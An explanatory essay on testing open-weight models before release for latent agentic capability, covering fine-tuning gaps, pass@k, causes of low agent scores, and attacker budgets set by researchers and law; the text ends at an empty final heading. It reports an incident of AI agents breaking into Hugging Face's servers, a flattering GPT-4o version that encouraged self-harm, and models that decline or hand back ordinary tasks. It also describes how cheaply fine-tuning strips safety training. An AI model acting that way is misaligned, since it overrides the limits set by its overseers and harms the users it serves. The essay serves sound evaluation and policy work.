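# Testing open-weight models for agentic capability under an assumed fine-tuning budget

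## Open weights, agents and the release-time test

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Developers usually test a model before releasing its weights, and they may report that it does not work as an agent, meaning that it cannot complete a task with many steps on its own when given a goal and some tools. But anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further, which is how developers make agents. A release-time score therefore covers only the version the developer tested, while the public can use the weights to make many others.

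Before release, an evaluator can do some of the training that a later modifier might do and measure how the model's performance changes. The shipped score is the model's performance as released, and the tuned score is its performance after the evaluator has trained it towards the task. The fine-tuning gap is the tuned score minus the shipped score. For example, a hypothetical model that completes 4 tasks in 100 as released and 31 after a week of training has a gap of 27 percentage points. The gap depends on the resources the evaluator puts into training, which should match the computing power, data, skill, time and outside help that a later modifier could plausibly bring. Together, these resources are called the attacker budget, although many people who modify open models are hobbyists or companies with no attack in mind.

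### What weights are, and why publishing them is final

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and returns a probability for every token that might come next. Billions of numbers inside the function, called weights, determine those probabilities. Training adjusts the weights so that the predictions fit the training text better. The program that runs them is short by comparison and often public, so anyone who has the trained weights has, for practical purposes, the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, accordingly treats the weights alone as enough for an open release. It adds that most frontier models called "open source" come without the training data or the training pipeline.

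Fine-tuning continues training a model from its published weights, adjusting them on new examples. It usually costs a small fraction of what the original training did, because the model has already learned language, facts and programming, which was the expensive part.

A company that keeps its weights private runs the model on its own servers and gives customers access through an interface, so it can watch for abuse, close accounts and replace one version with another. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI gave up the ability to withdraw a version in this way when it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b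 that August. When the paper was written, the model was being downloaded more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, and taking the page down would not have affected existing copies.

The developer of an open model also cannot ensure that every copy gets a fix, because users may not install the new version. The host of a closed model can fix a flaw for everyone at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this difference alongside the impossibility of recalling copies. A developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot reverse an open release.

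The main problem in testing open-weight models is that the developer loses control of the model once the weights are published. A developer who underestimates the capabilities of a closed model can correct the mistake while the model is in service, but errors in the tests behind an open release stay uncorrected. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) draws the same conclusion about pre-release work in general, and Tse and colleagues want developers to set the capability levels that trigger extra precautions more conservatively for open models than for closed ones.

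Overrating a model also has a downside, because open weights are useful for research and defense. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, with making independent safety research possible on a system near the frontier. CBS News reports in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models for part of its investigation because the safeguards on closed models misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack. The article also reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing that openness helps defenders find and fix vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, replied that open weights seemed at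 least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. They think the risk from a downloaded agent comes mainly from the person directing it and from accidents.

### How a model becomes an agent

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into three ingredients, each a matter of degree: intelligence, which is knowledge and the ability to reason with it; affordances, which are the actions open to a system; and goal-directedness, which is a preference for some outcomes over others. Developers typically supply these ingredients in stages.

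Developers first pretrain a model on a vast body of text, which produces a base model. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so a question may produce an answer or more questions, as in an exam paper. Bengio and colleagues think such a model knows a good deal but do not consider it goal-directed, because its training only fits it to the distribution of human writing.

Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on examples of the wanted behaviour. Chat assistants are trained on requests paired with good replies, while agents are trained on records of whole tasks, in which commands alternate with the computer's output and mistakes are followed by repairs. By learning to produce similar records, the model also learns to read each result before acting again.

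In agentic reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts at a task. The developer sets up an environment, such as a computer with a faulty program and a set of automatic tests, and has the model try to fix the program many times. Attempts that pass the tests earn a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the choices in those attempts more likely. Nobody has to write out the correct sequence of actions, but the developer needs a supply of tasks, a reliable way to check the results, and enough computing power to run thousands of attempts.

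The last part is the scaffold, the software around the model. A model by itself only produces text. The scaffold finds the command in that text, runs it, adds the output to the record and calls the model again, repeating this until the task is finished or it reaches a limit. Many scaffolds also keep notes for the model when the record grows too long. The scaffold does not change the weights, but Bengio and colleagues hold that it can make even an untuned base model behave in a goal-directed way by writing the goal into the input, so that the model's output is a sample of what a person with that goal would plausibly have written next.

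A developer can release a model at any stage of agentic training, and anyone who downloads it can continue the training. It is hard to judge from the model's failures how much more training it needs. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and one error ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes about 36% of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 82%. Real agents can often undo their errors, so this calculation is only an illustration, but it shows how a model may have nearly all the skills a task requires and still look like a poor agent.

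Evaluators therefore often count successes over several attempts. The measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A task that the model completes one time in ten has a pass@1 of 10%, a pass@10 of 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, and a pass@50 above 99%. A task that the model can never complete stays at zero for any number of attempts. A single attempt does little to distinguish the two tasks, and even ten attempts at the easier one will all fail about 35% of the time.

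The difference between rare success and no success matters a great deal once the weights are public. Someone running the model can make as many attempts as they can afford and keep the one that worked, provided they can recognise it. Reinforcement learning also needs at least occasional successes, because a model that never earns a reward gives the procedure nothing to reinforce. But pass@k overstates a model's capability on tasks where failure has consequences, such as an intrusion in which one failed attempt sets off an alarm and prevents further attempts.

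### Tools in place of agents

Some researchers would prefer that nobody build general agents, or at least that nobody need them. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services, each performing a bounded task for a client, such as translating a text, designing a part or searching for a better network architecture. Such a collection could produce agents among many other products, and developers can do without the risky ones. Drexler was both describing how the field already worked and advising it to keep working that way. He expected much of the safety to come from separating learning from performance. Development happens centrally, with testing, and each released version can be "a fixed, stable software object".

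Bengio's proposal, Scientist AI, goes further into the design of the model. Its core is a predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true and has no preference about the answer. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the formal case. The training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the predictor explains human goals without copying them. Training never rewards a prediction for what happens after somebody acts on it. Any agency is in a separate scaffold that people can inspect. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), the scaffold proposes installing a software patch, the predictor estimates the consequences, and a separate layer allows the installation only if the estimates are within preset safety limits.

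The mathematical result bounds the probability that training will produce a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause serious harm even with the guardrail in place. Under the paper's conditions, that probability is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any one level of training error and C is the most by which training could multiply that share. Bengio and Richardson's team argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, and that C stays small because training does not reward a predictor for its effects on the world.

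Releasing a model's weights weakens both proposals, because each relies on the developer to control what happens to the model after training. The model in Drexler's proposal stays fixed only until someone trains it again. Drexler himself wrote that no bright line separates services from agents and that people could use services to build dangerous agents. The 2025 Scientist AI paper describes how to turn its system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach a goal, carrying out the answer with outside software, and feeding back the result. The remedies it proposes are a guardrail, security around the system, and law. Someone who downloads the model can leave out the guardrail, and Casper and colleagues call external safety tools trivial to disable for anyone who holds the model. A downloader can also run agentic reinforcement learning on the predictor. The 2026 proof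 excludes that kind of training, so its bound no longer covers the resulting model. The 2026 paper also excludes deliberate misuse and the safety of agentic scaffolds from its scope. These problems don't apply to a Scientist AI that stays on its developer's servers.

Drexler's picture of AI as services is also dated. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a later reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that his report neglected foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many jobs. If a specialised product is a light adaptation of a general model, its weights may contain most of the general model's abilities, regardless of what the product does for its customers.

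How much latent agentic ability an open-weight model has is an empirical question. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities it leaves intact, and that a little more fine-tuning restores them. Filtering training data aims instead to keep a model from acquiring an ability at all. Casper and colleagues review the research on this method and conclude that filtering out an entire scientific field can give lasting protection, but filtering out a tendency, such as toxic language, does not. Even for whole fields, the results are mixed, and one attempt on gpt-oss was ineffective.

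The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites research in which fewer than 100 training examples undid techniques meant to make open models resist harmful tuning. Because that result concerns removing safeguards, it does not establish how much training a model would need to stay on course through a long task, which may be far more.

### Which releases the question concerns

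Many leading open-weight models of 2026 already work as agents when released. According to CBS News, Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, advertises that its model beats some of the best closed models at rebuilding software projects from scratch. Such models already have agentic capability, so an evaluator can only ask how much stronger further training would make it.

Claims that a model is not an agent come mainly with other kinds of release. One is a base model, which has not yet had the later stages of training that other developers carry out routinely. Another is a narrow model, for proteins or weather for instance, which may lack the language and programming skills an agent needs, so a downloader might have to add much more than practice. The hardest case to judge is a general model that its developer has deliberately kept tool-like by training it to answer questions and hand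 decisions back to the user. Its knowledge is broad, and its restraint may be only a thin wrapper of the kind Jain and colleagues describe.

Tse and colleagues point out that serving and tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which confines the risk at the frontier mostly to well-resourced actors. They also note that a modified model can spread like any other file. If one capable group publishes its modified model, others can use it without repeating the training, though they still need the computing power to run it. The strongest group likely to share a modified model is therefore a better guide to what an evaluator should assume than the typical downloader is.

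Evaluators who test an open-weight model before release have to decide whether testing the shipped model can be enough or whether they must also fine-tune it themselves. If they fine-tune it, they have to decide how large a budget to assume a later modifier will have. They then have to decide how any capability gap they measure between the shipped and fine-tuned versions should affect the decision to publish.

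## What testing the shipped model can and cannot show

Testing the shipped model can show that it is already a capable agent. If the model does poorly, the test cannot show that it will still do poorly after fine-tuning, because the test measures only the model as shipped.

Let S(M) be the score of model M on a fixed set of tasks, with a fixed number of attempts at each. A modification m can be further training, a direct edit to the weights or a better scaffold, and its cost covers the money, computing power, data and skill it takes. The capability ceiling of M at budget b is the best score that anyone could reach by modifying M at cost b or less:

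C(M, b) = the maximum of S(m(M)) over all modifications m that cost at most b.

Leaving the model unmodified fits within any budget, so the shipped score is one of the scores over which the maximum is taken. Therefore C(M, b) ≥ S(M) for every budget, which makes the shipped score a lower bound on the ceiling. The definition does not limit how far above that bound the ceiling may be. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) makes the same argument about any test that varies only a model's input. Testers cannot search every possible input, and people who hold the weights can change more than the input.

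The shipped model's score is a lower bound on what the model can do after fine-tuning. If the score is already above the level that the developer considers too dangerous to publish, no fine-tuning is needed to establish the danger. A low score is misleading if the developer treats it as an estimate of the most the model could do after fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning a model before testing it doesn't fully show the most it can do, because an evaluator tries only a handful of the possible modifications. Strictly, simulated tampering gives a higher lower bound on what a model can do, although Tse and colleagues write that it gives "tighter upper bounds". The tuned score is a fair estimate of the most the model can do only if the evaluator has reason to think that nobody with the same budget would do much better, for example because the evaluator had better training tools than later modifiers will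 have.

### Capability and propensity

An agent score depends on both a model's capability, meaning what it can do, and its propensity, meaning what it tends to do by default. A model that could finish a task but hands it back to the user scores the same as one that could not finish it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) draws a similar distinction between competence, which is having a capability, and performance, which is showing it.

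Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, express the difference mathematically. For capabilities they use a standard model from educational testing, in which the probability of success is

P = σ(a(θ − d)).

Here θ is the model's ability, d is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success depends on the difference between them, and σ is a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For a propensity they multiply two such curves, so that, apart from a scaling factor,

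P = σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)).

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only when θ is between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. Readiness to act without asking is a plausible example, since an agent can have too little and return every task unfinished, or too much and delete files it should have asked about.

To test the model, Romero-Alvarado's team wrote multiple-choice questions easy enough that lack of ability would not be an obstacle. They then pushed six families of language models towards either end of four propensities, including risk aversion and the tendency to make claims about things they do not know. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and propensity and capability together predicted it better than either did alone. This is good evidence that propensities are worth measuring. But the team could shift the same models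 in both directions, which is a reason not to expect the default propensities measured in a model to survive modification.

Training a model not to act lowers its propensity to act, which can make the shipped model's score a very loose lower bound on the score it could reach after fine-tuning. If a developer trains the model to decline every request for action, the shipped score is zero, but the score it could reach after fine-tuning barely changes once the budget covers undoing that training. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar case on one biology test of gpt-oss. The released model scored 0.0 because it refused to answer, while a version that OpenAI had fine-tuned beat human experts.

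### Four reasons for a low agent score

A model may fail an agentic task because it refuses, because it cannot write commands in the format the scaffold requires, because it has had no training in long tasks, or because it lacks a skill the task needs. The score does not distinguish these causes, and even a breakdown of errors may not. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, has an error class called "omitted tool call" that includes both replies that decline to help and replies that attribute the failure to a tool timeout. An evaluator usually has to read the records of the attempts to know what went wrong.

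Refusal is the cheapest behavior to remove. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), removing safety training takes a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars of computing. Those figures are for refusals of harmful requests. A model's tendency to hand back ordinary long tasks unfinished may be just as easy to remove, but its developer may also have trained it with far more examples, so the evaluator should measure how much data and computing its removal takes.

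Format problems take almost as little training to fix, and sometimes none. An agent acts by calling tools, and a tool schema lists each tool's name and arguments. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) rewrote the same tools as up to 32 schemas that allowed the same actions, for example by merging several functions into one or splitting one call into a chain of calls. Across eleven models given the same 2,748 tasks, success rates ranged from 0% to 97% depending on the schema. Merging all the functions in a domain into one tool lowered the open models' success rates by a median of 19 percentage points, and the hardest schema differed between model families. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, likewise finds that errors in tool calls are concentrated in parameters and function names rather than in understanding the task.

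A low score with one interface is therefore weak evidence of a low ceiling. This is especially clear for base models. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that they often produce malformed runs in standard scaffolds but can finish some real software tasks in a scaffold adapted to them. Liu's team found that training fixed failures with a schema only if the training data included that schema. This is a problem for a company that wants a dependable product, but someone modifying the model for their own use needs only one schema that works.

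Lack of training in long tasks is harder to fix. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) placed a small model and its reinforcement-trained version in identical situations partway through a task and scored the next action of each. The trained version chose better in only 46.8% of situations in a programming benchmark and 42.8% in a navigation game, but these figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7% when the researchers inserted a mistake just beforehand. After such mistakes, it completed 38.5% of the programming tasks, against 22.9% for the original. Training mainly improved the model's ability to recover and keep going, and the trained version's advantage shrank or even reversed when the researchers allowed only a few turns. Evaluators who tightly limit steps may therefore miss much of what training adds.

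A model that lacks this practice can also be much closer to success than its score suggests. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) examined 83 failed runs on DeepSWE, a set of software tasks, from a model that had not yet been through agentic reinforcement learning. The median failed run passed 86% of the required tests, but all 83 scored zero. The cost of the training that turns near-misses into successes depends on the size of the model and the length of the task.

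The remaining reason is that the model lacks the skill. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which the model must acquire through training. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tried to determine whether reinforcement learning brings out latent capabilities or adds absent ones. They define a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it would solve at least once given unlimited attempts, each with a fixed number of rounds of tool use. In practice, they gave a 7-billion-parameter model 64 attempts per problem, before and after training it on 200 questions.

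On 100 questions that required two searches, the second depending on the result of the first, reinforcement learning added five problems that the original model had never solved and lost one. Supervised fine-tuning on the same 200 training questions added three and lost seven. Zhai's team conclude that reinforcement learning can teach an agent new abilities, but the evidence for this is thin. In mathematics, which was not part of the training, the reinforcement-trained model gained three problems and lost three, so changes of this size can arise by chance. Failing a problem 64 times also doesn't prove that a model can't solve it, because a model that succeeds 2% of the time has about a 27% chance of failing 64 times in a row. The experiment does suggest that a small amount of training leaves the set of problems a model can solve mostly unchanged. The research on filtered training data, though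 mixed, suggests the same.

### Two models with the same score

An invented example shows how much the reason for failure matters. Suppose that a model completes a task only if it agrees to try, follows the tool format, stays on course and has the necessary skills, and that these conditions are independent. Its score is then the product of the probabilities of the four conditions.

| | Model A | Model B |
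|---|---|---|
| Agrees to try | 10% | 100% |
| Keeps to the tool format | 80% | 96% |
| Stays on course | 75% | 50% |
| Has the skills | 80% | 10% |
| **Shipped score** | **4.8%** | **4.8%** |
| After cheap training ends refusals and format errors | 60% | 5% |
| After longer training also raises staying on course to 90% | 72% | 9% |

If no other modification at those budgets does better, the last two rows show the highest scores the models can reach. A developer could truthfully report that both models, as shipped, fail more than 95% of the tasks. But Model A is a strong agent that mostly declines to act, while Model B would need to learn most of the subject.

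Repeated attempts can sometimes reveal the difference without any training. Suppose each model either has or lacks the skills for a given task, while format errors and lapses vary from one attempt to the next. If Model A's refusals also vary at random, it would succeed at least once on about 76% of tasks when given 50 attempts at each, compared with 10% for Model B. But if Model A refuses the same 90% of tasks every time, it would succeed on only about 8% and look slightly worse than Model B. An evaluator therefore learns less from repeated attempts when the developer has trained the model to refuse more consistently.

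### When the shipped model is the right one to test

Testing the model as released is still worthwhile, because most people who use an open model will probably never train it. Ordinary users, one of the four groups that Tse and colleagues describe, do not alter the weights, although they may use published jailbreaks and other ready-made ways around the safeguards. This description does not estimate the group's size. The shipped model's behaviour matters directly to these users, provided that they run the shipped version.

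Most users never fine-tune, which is a good reason to test the shipped model, but they may still run modified copies that the evaluator didn't test. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* notes that public repositories hold millions of models, many of them tuned, merged or compressed versions of a much smaller number of releases, and that nobody has to test these derivatives before people use them.

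Accidents give a stronger reason to test the shipped model. If the concern is that an agent will wipe a database because it is too ready to act, the test needs to examine its default behavior rather than that of a version trained for maximum capability. Qin and colleagues object to fine-tuning before a test partly because it "changes the model being evaluated", and they are right about accidents with unmodified weights. For those accidents, testing the shipped model is enough if the test covers the scaffolds and tool schemas that people will use. Liu's results show why this coverage matters, since a schema change that looks harmless could make a model act when it had seemed unable to.

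Testing the shipped model is not enough to assess the risk of accidents with customised versions. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data unintentionally weakened a model's safety training. A business that adapts a cautious model to its own documents may therefore end up with a less cautious one. An evaluator could check for this by applying a few typical commercial adaptations to the model and repeating the propensity tests, without trying to maximise its capability.

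Defenders of tool-like defaults can also argue that they make misuse more expensive by raising the smallest budget at which C(M, b) reaches a dangerous level. Even a small increase may stop someone who has no technical skill and little patience. But Casper and colleagues warn that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, although they think it unclear whether getting the training data is a serious obstacle. Data could be a larger obstacle for agentic training, which also needs practice environments. People who download a modified copy avoid the cost altogether, and Wallace and colleagues note that "uncensored" versions of many open models are already public. The shipped model's score doesn't measure the cost of removing a tool-like default, so an evaluator has to try removing it to find out whether it is a meaningful barrier.

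For deliberate misuse, then, a low score on the shipped model is not enough.

### How far the requirement should go

Organisations with different interests support testing open models after fine-tuning. Wallace's team at OpenAI say the "one key flaw" in tests of refusal is that they study the released version. Casper and colleagues, who include researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and universities, say that assessing the real risks of open models requires testing them under tampering. Tse and colleagues, writing partly for a company that publishes its own weights, treat adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before release.

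None of them calls for testing every possible modification. The objections to the requirement are mostly about cost and scope. Casper and colleagues describe exhaustive testing as "computationally prohibitive", since even one kind of fine-tuning can vary in data, algorithm, learning rate and length. Qin and colleagues want to compare many versions of a model during its development, and they object to the expense of tuning each one. Developers have largely avoided this expense so far. Casper and colleagues found no tampering tests in the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models.

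Tse and colleagues would allow simplified evaluation for releases well below the frontier. This is sensible where better models are already available to anyone who wants to misuse them, because a weaker release adds little to what they can do. But the developer has to show that the model is well below the frontier, and a low agent score for the shipped model does not show this. Model A in the example would qualify with its score of 4.8%, then reach 60% after cheap training. Broad tests of knowledge and programming would be a better first screen, since a model that does well on those but badly as an agent is most likely to improve greatly with such training.

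OpenAI limited its own fine-tuning of gpt-oss to biology and cybersecurity. It left out AI self-improvement, the third risk category in its safety framework, because it judged that the model was not close to a high level there and that incremental fine-tuning was unlikely to raise "these agentic capabilities" substantially. This was reasonable for gpt-oss because the model had already had extensive reinforcement learning before release. It would be a poor precedent for a model whose developer had left out agentic training or trained it to hand tasks back to the user.

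## How large an attacker budget to assume

Two teams have each fine-tuned an open-weight model as an attacker might and published the budget they assumed, and the two budgets differ by a factor of tens of thousands. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI assumed an adversary who could spend seven figures in US dollars renting GPUs, the chips used to train AI models. This adversary also had machine-learning expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning and the ability to collect training data in the dangerous field, but could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, a study led from Princeton University, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave their attacker 8 GPU-hours on H100s, equivalent to using one of these Nvidia chips for eight hours. The attacker had no access to a stronger model or outside knowledge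 and could learn only from the results of its own attempts.

At an illustrative rental price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, 8 GPU-hours cost $20. A million dollars, the bottom of OpenAI's range, buys 400,000 GPU-hours, which is 50,000 times as many. At $5 per GPU-hour the ratio would be 25,000, and it would still be large at any plausible price.

The teams chose different budgets because they wanted to show different things. Wei's team wanted to find out how much an attacker gains from even a little computing, so they used a budget they call "very small". It was enough to raise their agent's success rate on one set of hacking puzzles by more than 40% relative to its starting rate. OpenAI wanted to estimate the most that sophisticated actors could do. Like the score of a model as shipped, a result from a small budget is only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. It can reveal a danger,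 but a model that stays harmless after $20 of training might not after $2 million. A developer who wants to reassure the public needs to test with a budget at least as large as that of the strongest attacker the reassurance is meant to cover.

### Where the law draws lines

Legislators and regulators have set numerical thresholds for how much further training turns someone else's model into a new one for which the modifier is responsible. These thresholds show how much later training lawmakers expected the original developer to anticipate, although they are not attacker budgets.

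The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost above $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties. The original developer would have kept some responsibility for smaller modifications. In its testing procedure, it would have had to take reasonable care to evaluate whether derivatives of the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. It would also have had to describe in detail how its tests assessed the risks of post-training modifications, which the bill defined to include fine-tuning, adding tools, removing safeguards and combining the model with other software. The governor vetoed the bill that September, and CalMatters'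 *SB 1047* (2024) lists it as failed.

The fine-tuning provisions changed as the bill moved through the legislature. An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes a version in which a hazardous capability counted even if it would appear only after fine-tuning or other later changes. The version that went before the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations but no dollar condition. The final text has both, but in what looks like a drafting error, it describes a fine-tuned derivative as a copy made with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and at a cost above $10 million. Read literally, this excludes a copy fine-tuned for $1 million, although the clause on testing for post-training modifications would still have applied to it.

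The European Commission's (2025) *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which interpret the EU's AI Act, use a relative compute threshold to help determine when someone who modifies another provider's model becomes a provider too. Under the Act, a "provider" develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market. The modifier becomes the provider of the new version if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier cannot know or estimate that amount, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. The Commission preferred a share to a fixed number because training on the same amount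 of new data takes more compute in a larger model.

The Commission justifies the rule by arguing that the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such a large modification would change the systemic risk. This suggests, though the Commission does not say so in the guidelines, that a provider can be expected to foresee much of what smaller modifications would do. The Commission also concedes that few modifications currently reach the threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the guidelines as not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has had the power to fine providers since 2 August 2026. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge interprets the one-third figure as a general presumption within a case-by-case assessment.

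The conversion below puts all these figures in the same units, assuming that an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second (about 40% of its rated speed) and again costs $2.50 an hour.

| Figure | H100 GPU-hours | Cost | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker assumed by Wei and colleagues | 8 | $20 | 1.2 × 10^19 |
| Attacker assumed by Wallace and colleagues | 0.4 to 4 million | $1 million to $10 million | 5.8 × 10^23 to 5.8 × 10^24 |
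| EU threshold, for a model trained with 10^25 operations | 2.3 million | $5.8 million | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| SB 1047 fine-tuning threshold | 21 million | $52 million | 3 × 10^25 |

The estimates are rough, particularly for reinforcement learning, which tends to leave chips idle more often than ordinary training does and so gets fewer operations from each dollar. Even so, the EU threshold for a model of this size falls within OpenAI's range. If the inference above is right, a provider that tested against every modification it could be expected to foresee would assume a budget much like OpenAI's. California's line is at least five times higher. Its $10 million condition would have made no difference until computing became about five times cheaper, because 3 × 10^25 operations cost far more than $10 million at these prices.

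### Standards without a number

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also sets a standard for how hard developers should try to elicit a model's capabilities in their own tests. Providers can sign the Code as one way of demonstrating that they comply with the EU AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires signatories to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that match both the capabilities of potential misusers and the expected context of use. The examples include fine-tuning, scaffolding, tools and more computing per answer.

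This wording makes it hard to justify testing an open-weight model without fine-tuning, because potential misusers can fine-tune it. But it leaves the developer to decide who those misusers are. One developer could assume students and another a criminal organisation, and both could claim to meet the standard with budgets as different as those of Wei's team and OpenAI.

American guidance on the subject is voluntary. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) announced a second public draft of best practices from the US standards agency and invited comments until 15 March 2025. The draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), has one appendix for chemical and biological misuse and another for cyber misuse. Attacker budgets should also be separate for these fields. A computer can check automatically whether an intrusion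 worked, so an attacker who spends more on chips can readily give the model more practice. Checking a laboratory procedure may take an expert or an experiment, which makes the same amount of practice slower and more expensive.

### What a dollar figure leaves out

OpenAI's seven figures pay for GPU time. An attacker also needs training environments, skill, time and perhaps a stronger model to help, and must decide how many attempts to make once training is over. The budget b in the capability ceiling C(M, b) is therefore really a list:

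b = (compute, environments, skill, time, helper models, attempts).

Wei and colleagues separate the compute an attacker uses to improve the agent beforehand (adaptation-time compute) from the compute used to run it on a target (deployment-time compute). Adaptation produces broader improvements that carry over to other targets, and the attacker can share the improved agent. Deployment-time compute mostly helps with the task at hand, and every new user has to spend it again.

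Besides chips, reinforcement learning requires environments in which the model can practise. In Wei's threat model, the attacker scouts the target, builds a copy of it, lets the agent practise on the copy, and trains the model on the successful attempts. For one benchmark, the team set aside 54 tasks for practice. OpenAI had much more material. Its biology training included the browsing data it had used to train Deep Research, its web-research product, and internal datasets, one of them created with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. An outsider with a million dollars for chips would have to buy or build substitutes for this data.

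Skill affects how much an attacker gets from the same chips and data. Wallace and colleagues had the training software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models and people who knew how to run it. They also note that assembling some of their biology data probably takes more expertise than a novice has. Their simulated attacker was therefore likely stronger in this respect than most real groups with the same computing budget.

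The simulated attacker probably had less time than a real one would. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method before the release, and OpenAI limited the review to recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days using obtainable data. Attackers have no launch date, so they can study the records of a failed run, change the environment and start again months later. A budget in GPU-hours doesn't determine how long the work takes either, since 400,000 GPU-hours last about 17 days on a thousand chips and nearly six years on eight.

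The two teams disagree most clearly about helper models. OpenAI used o3, its own closed model, which was stronger than gpt-oss on most of the tests, to insert errors into biological protocols so that gpt-oss could practise finding them. Wei's team ruled out this kind of help because it would make it unclear whether the danger came from the model under test or from the outside source. That is a good reason if the question is who caused a harm. SB 1047 similarly excluded harms caused by a covered model combined with other software, including other models, when the covered model did not materially contribute. But the restriction is unrealistic as a prediction of what attackers will do. A closed model that refuses to help with an intrusion may still write harmless-looking practice tasks, debug training code or grade answers. An evaluator who wants to know how capable an open model can become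 should allow such help and state which helper was used.

Evaluators often treat the number of attempts as a detail of scoring, so it is easy to overlook. Wei's team list the number of attempts behind earlier cybersecurity results: 3 for the benchmark Cybench, 10 in a British and American government test of OpenAI's o1, 12 in OpenAI's report on o3 and 30 in Anthropic's on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a task on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is about 6% with 3 attempts, 22% with 12 and 45% with 30. Two evaluators could therefore report very different scores for the same trained model just because they allowed different numbers of attempts.

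The number of attempts an attacker gets depends on the target. Wei and colleagues allow only one attempt in what they call stateful environments, where the effects of earlier actions persist. The assumed budget should therefore allow few attempts for intrusions into live systems and many for work an attacker can do in private, such as studying a copy of a program.

A budget has several parts, so two budgets can't always be ranked by size. Suppose a criminal group has $2 million for chips but no practice environments, while a university team has $20,000, a thousand well-made environments and people who have trained agents before. The university team might well produce the better agent. An evaluator who simulated only the criminal group could therefore underestimate what others can do, despite testing the larger dollar figure. Evaluators can address this by publishing every part of the budget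 they assumed, so that readers can see which parts were generous and which were tight.

### The typical attacker or the best-resourced one

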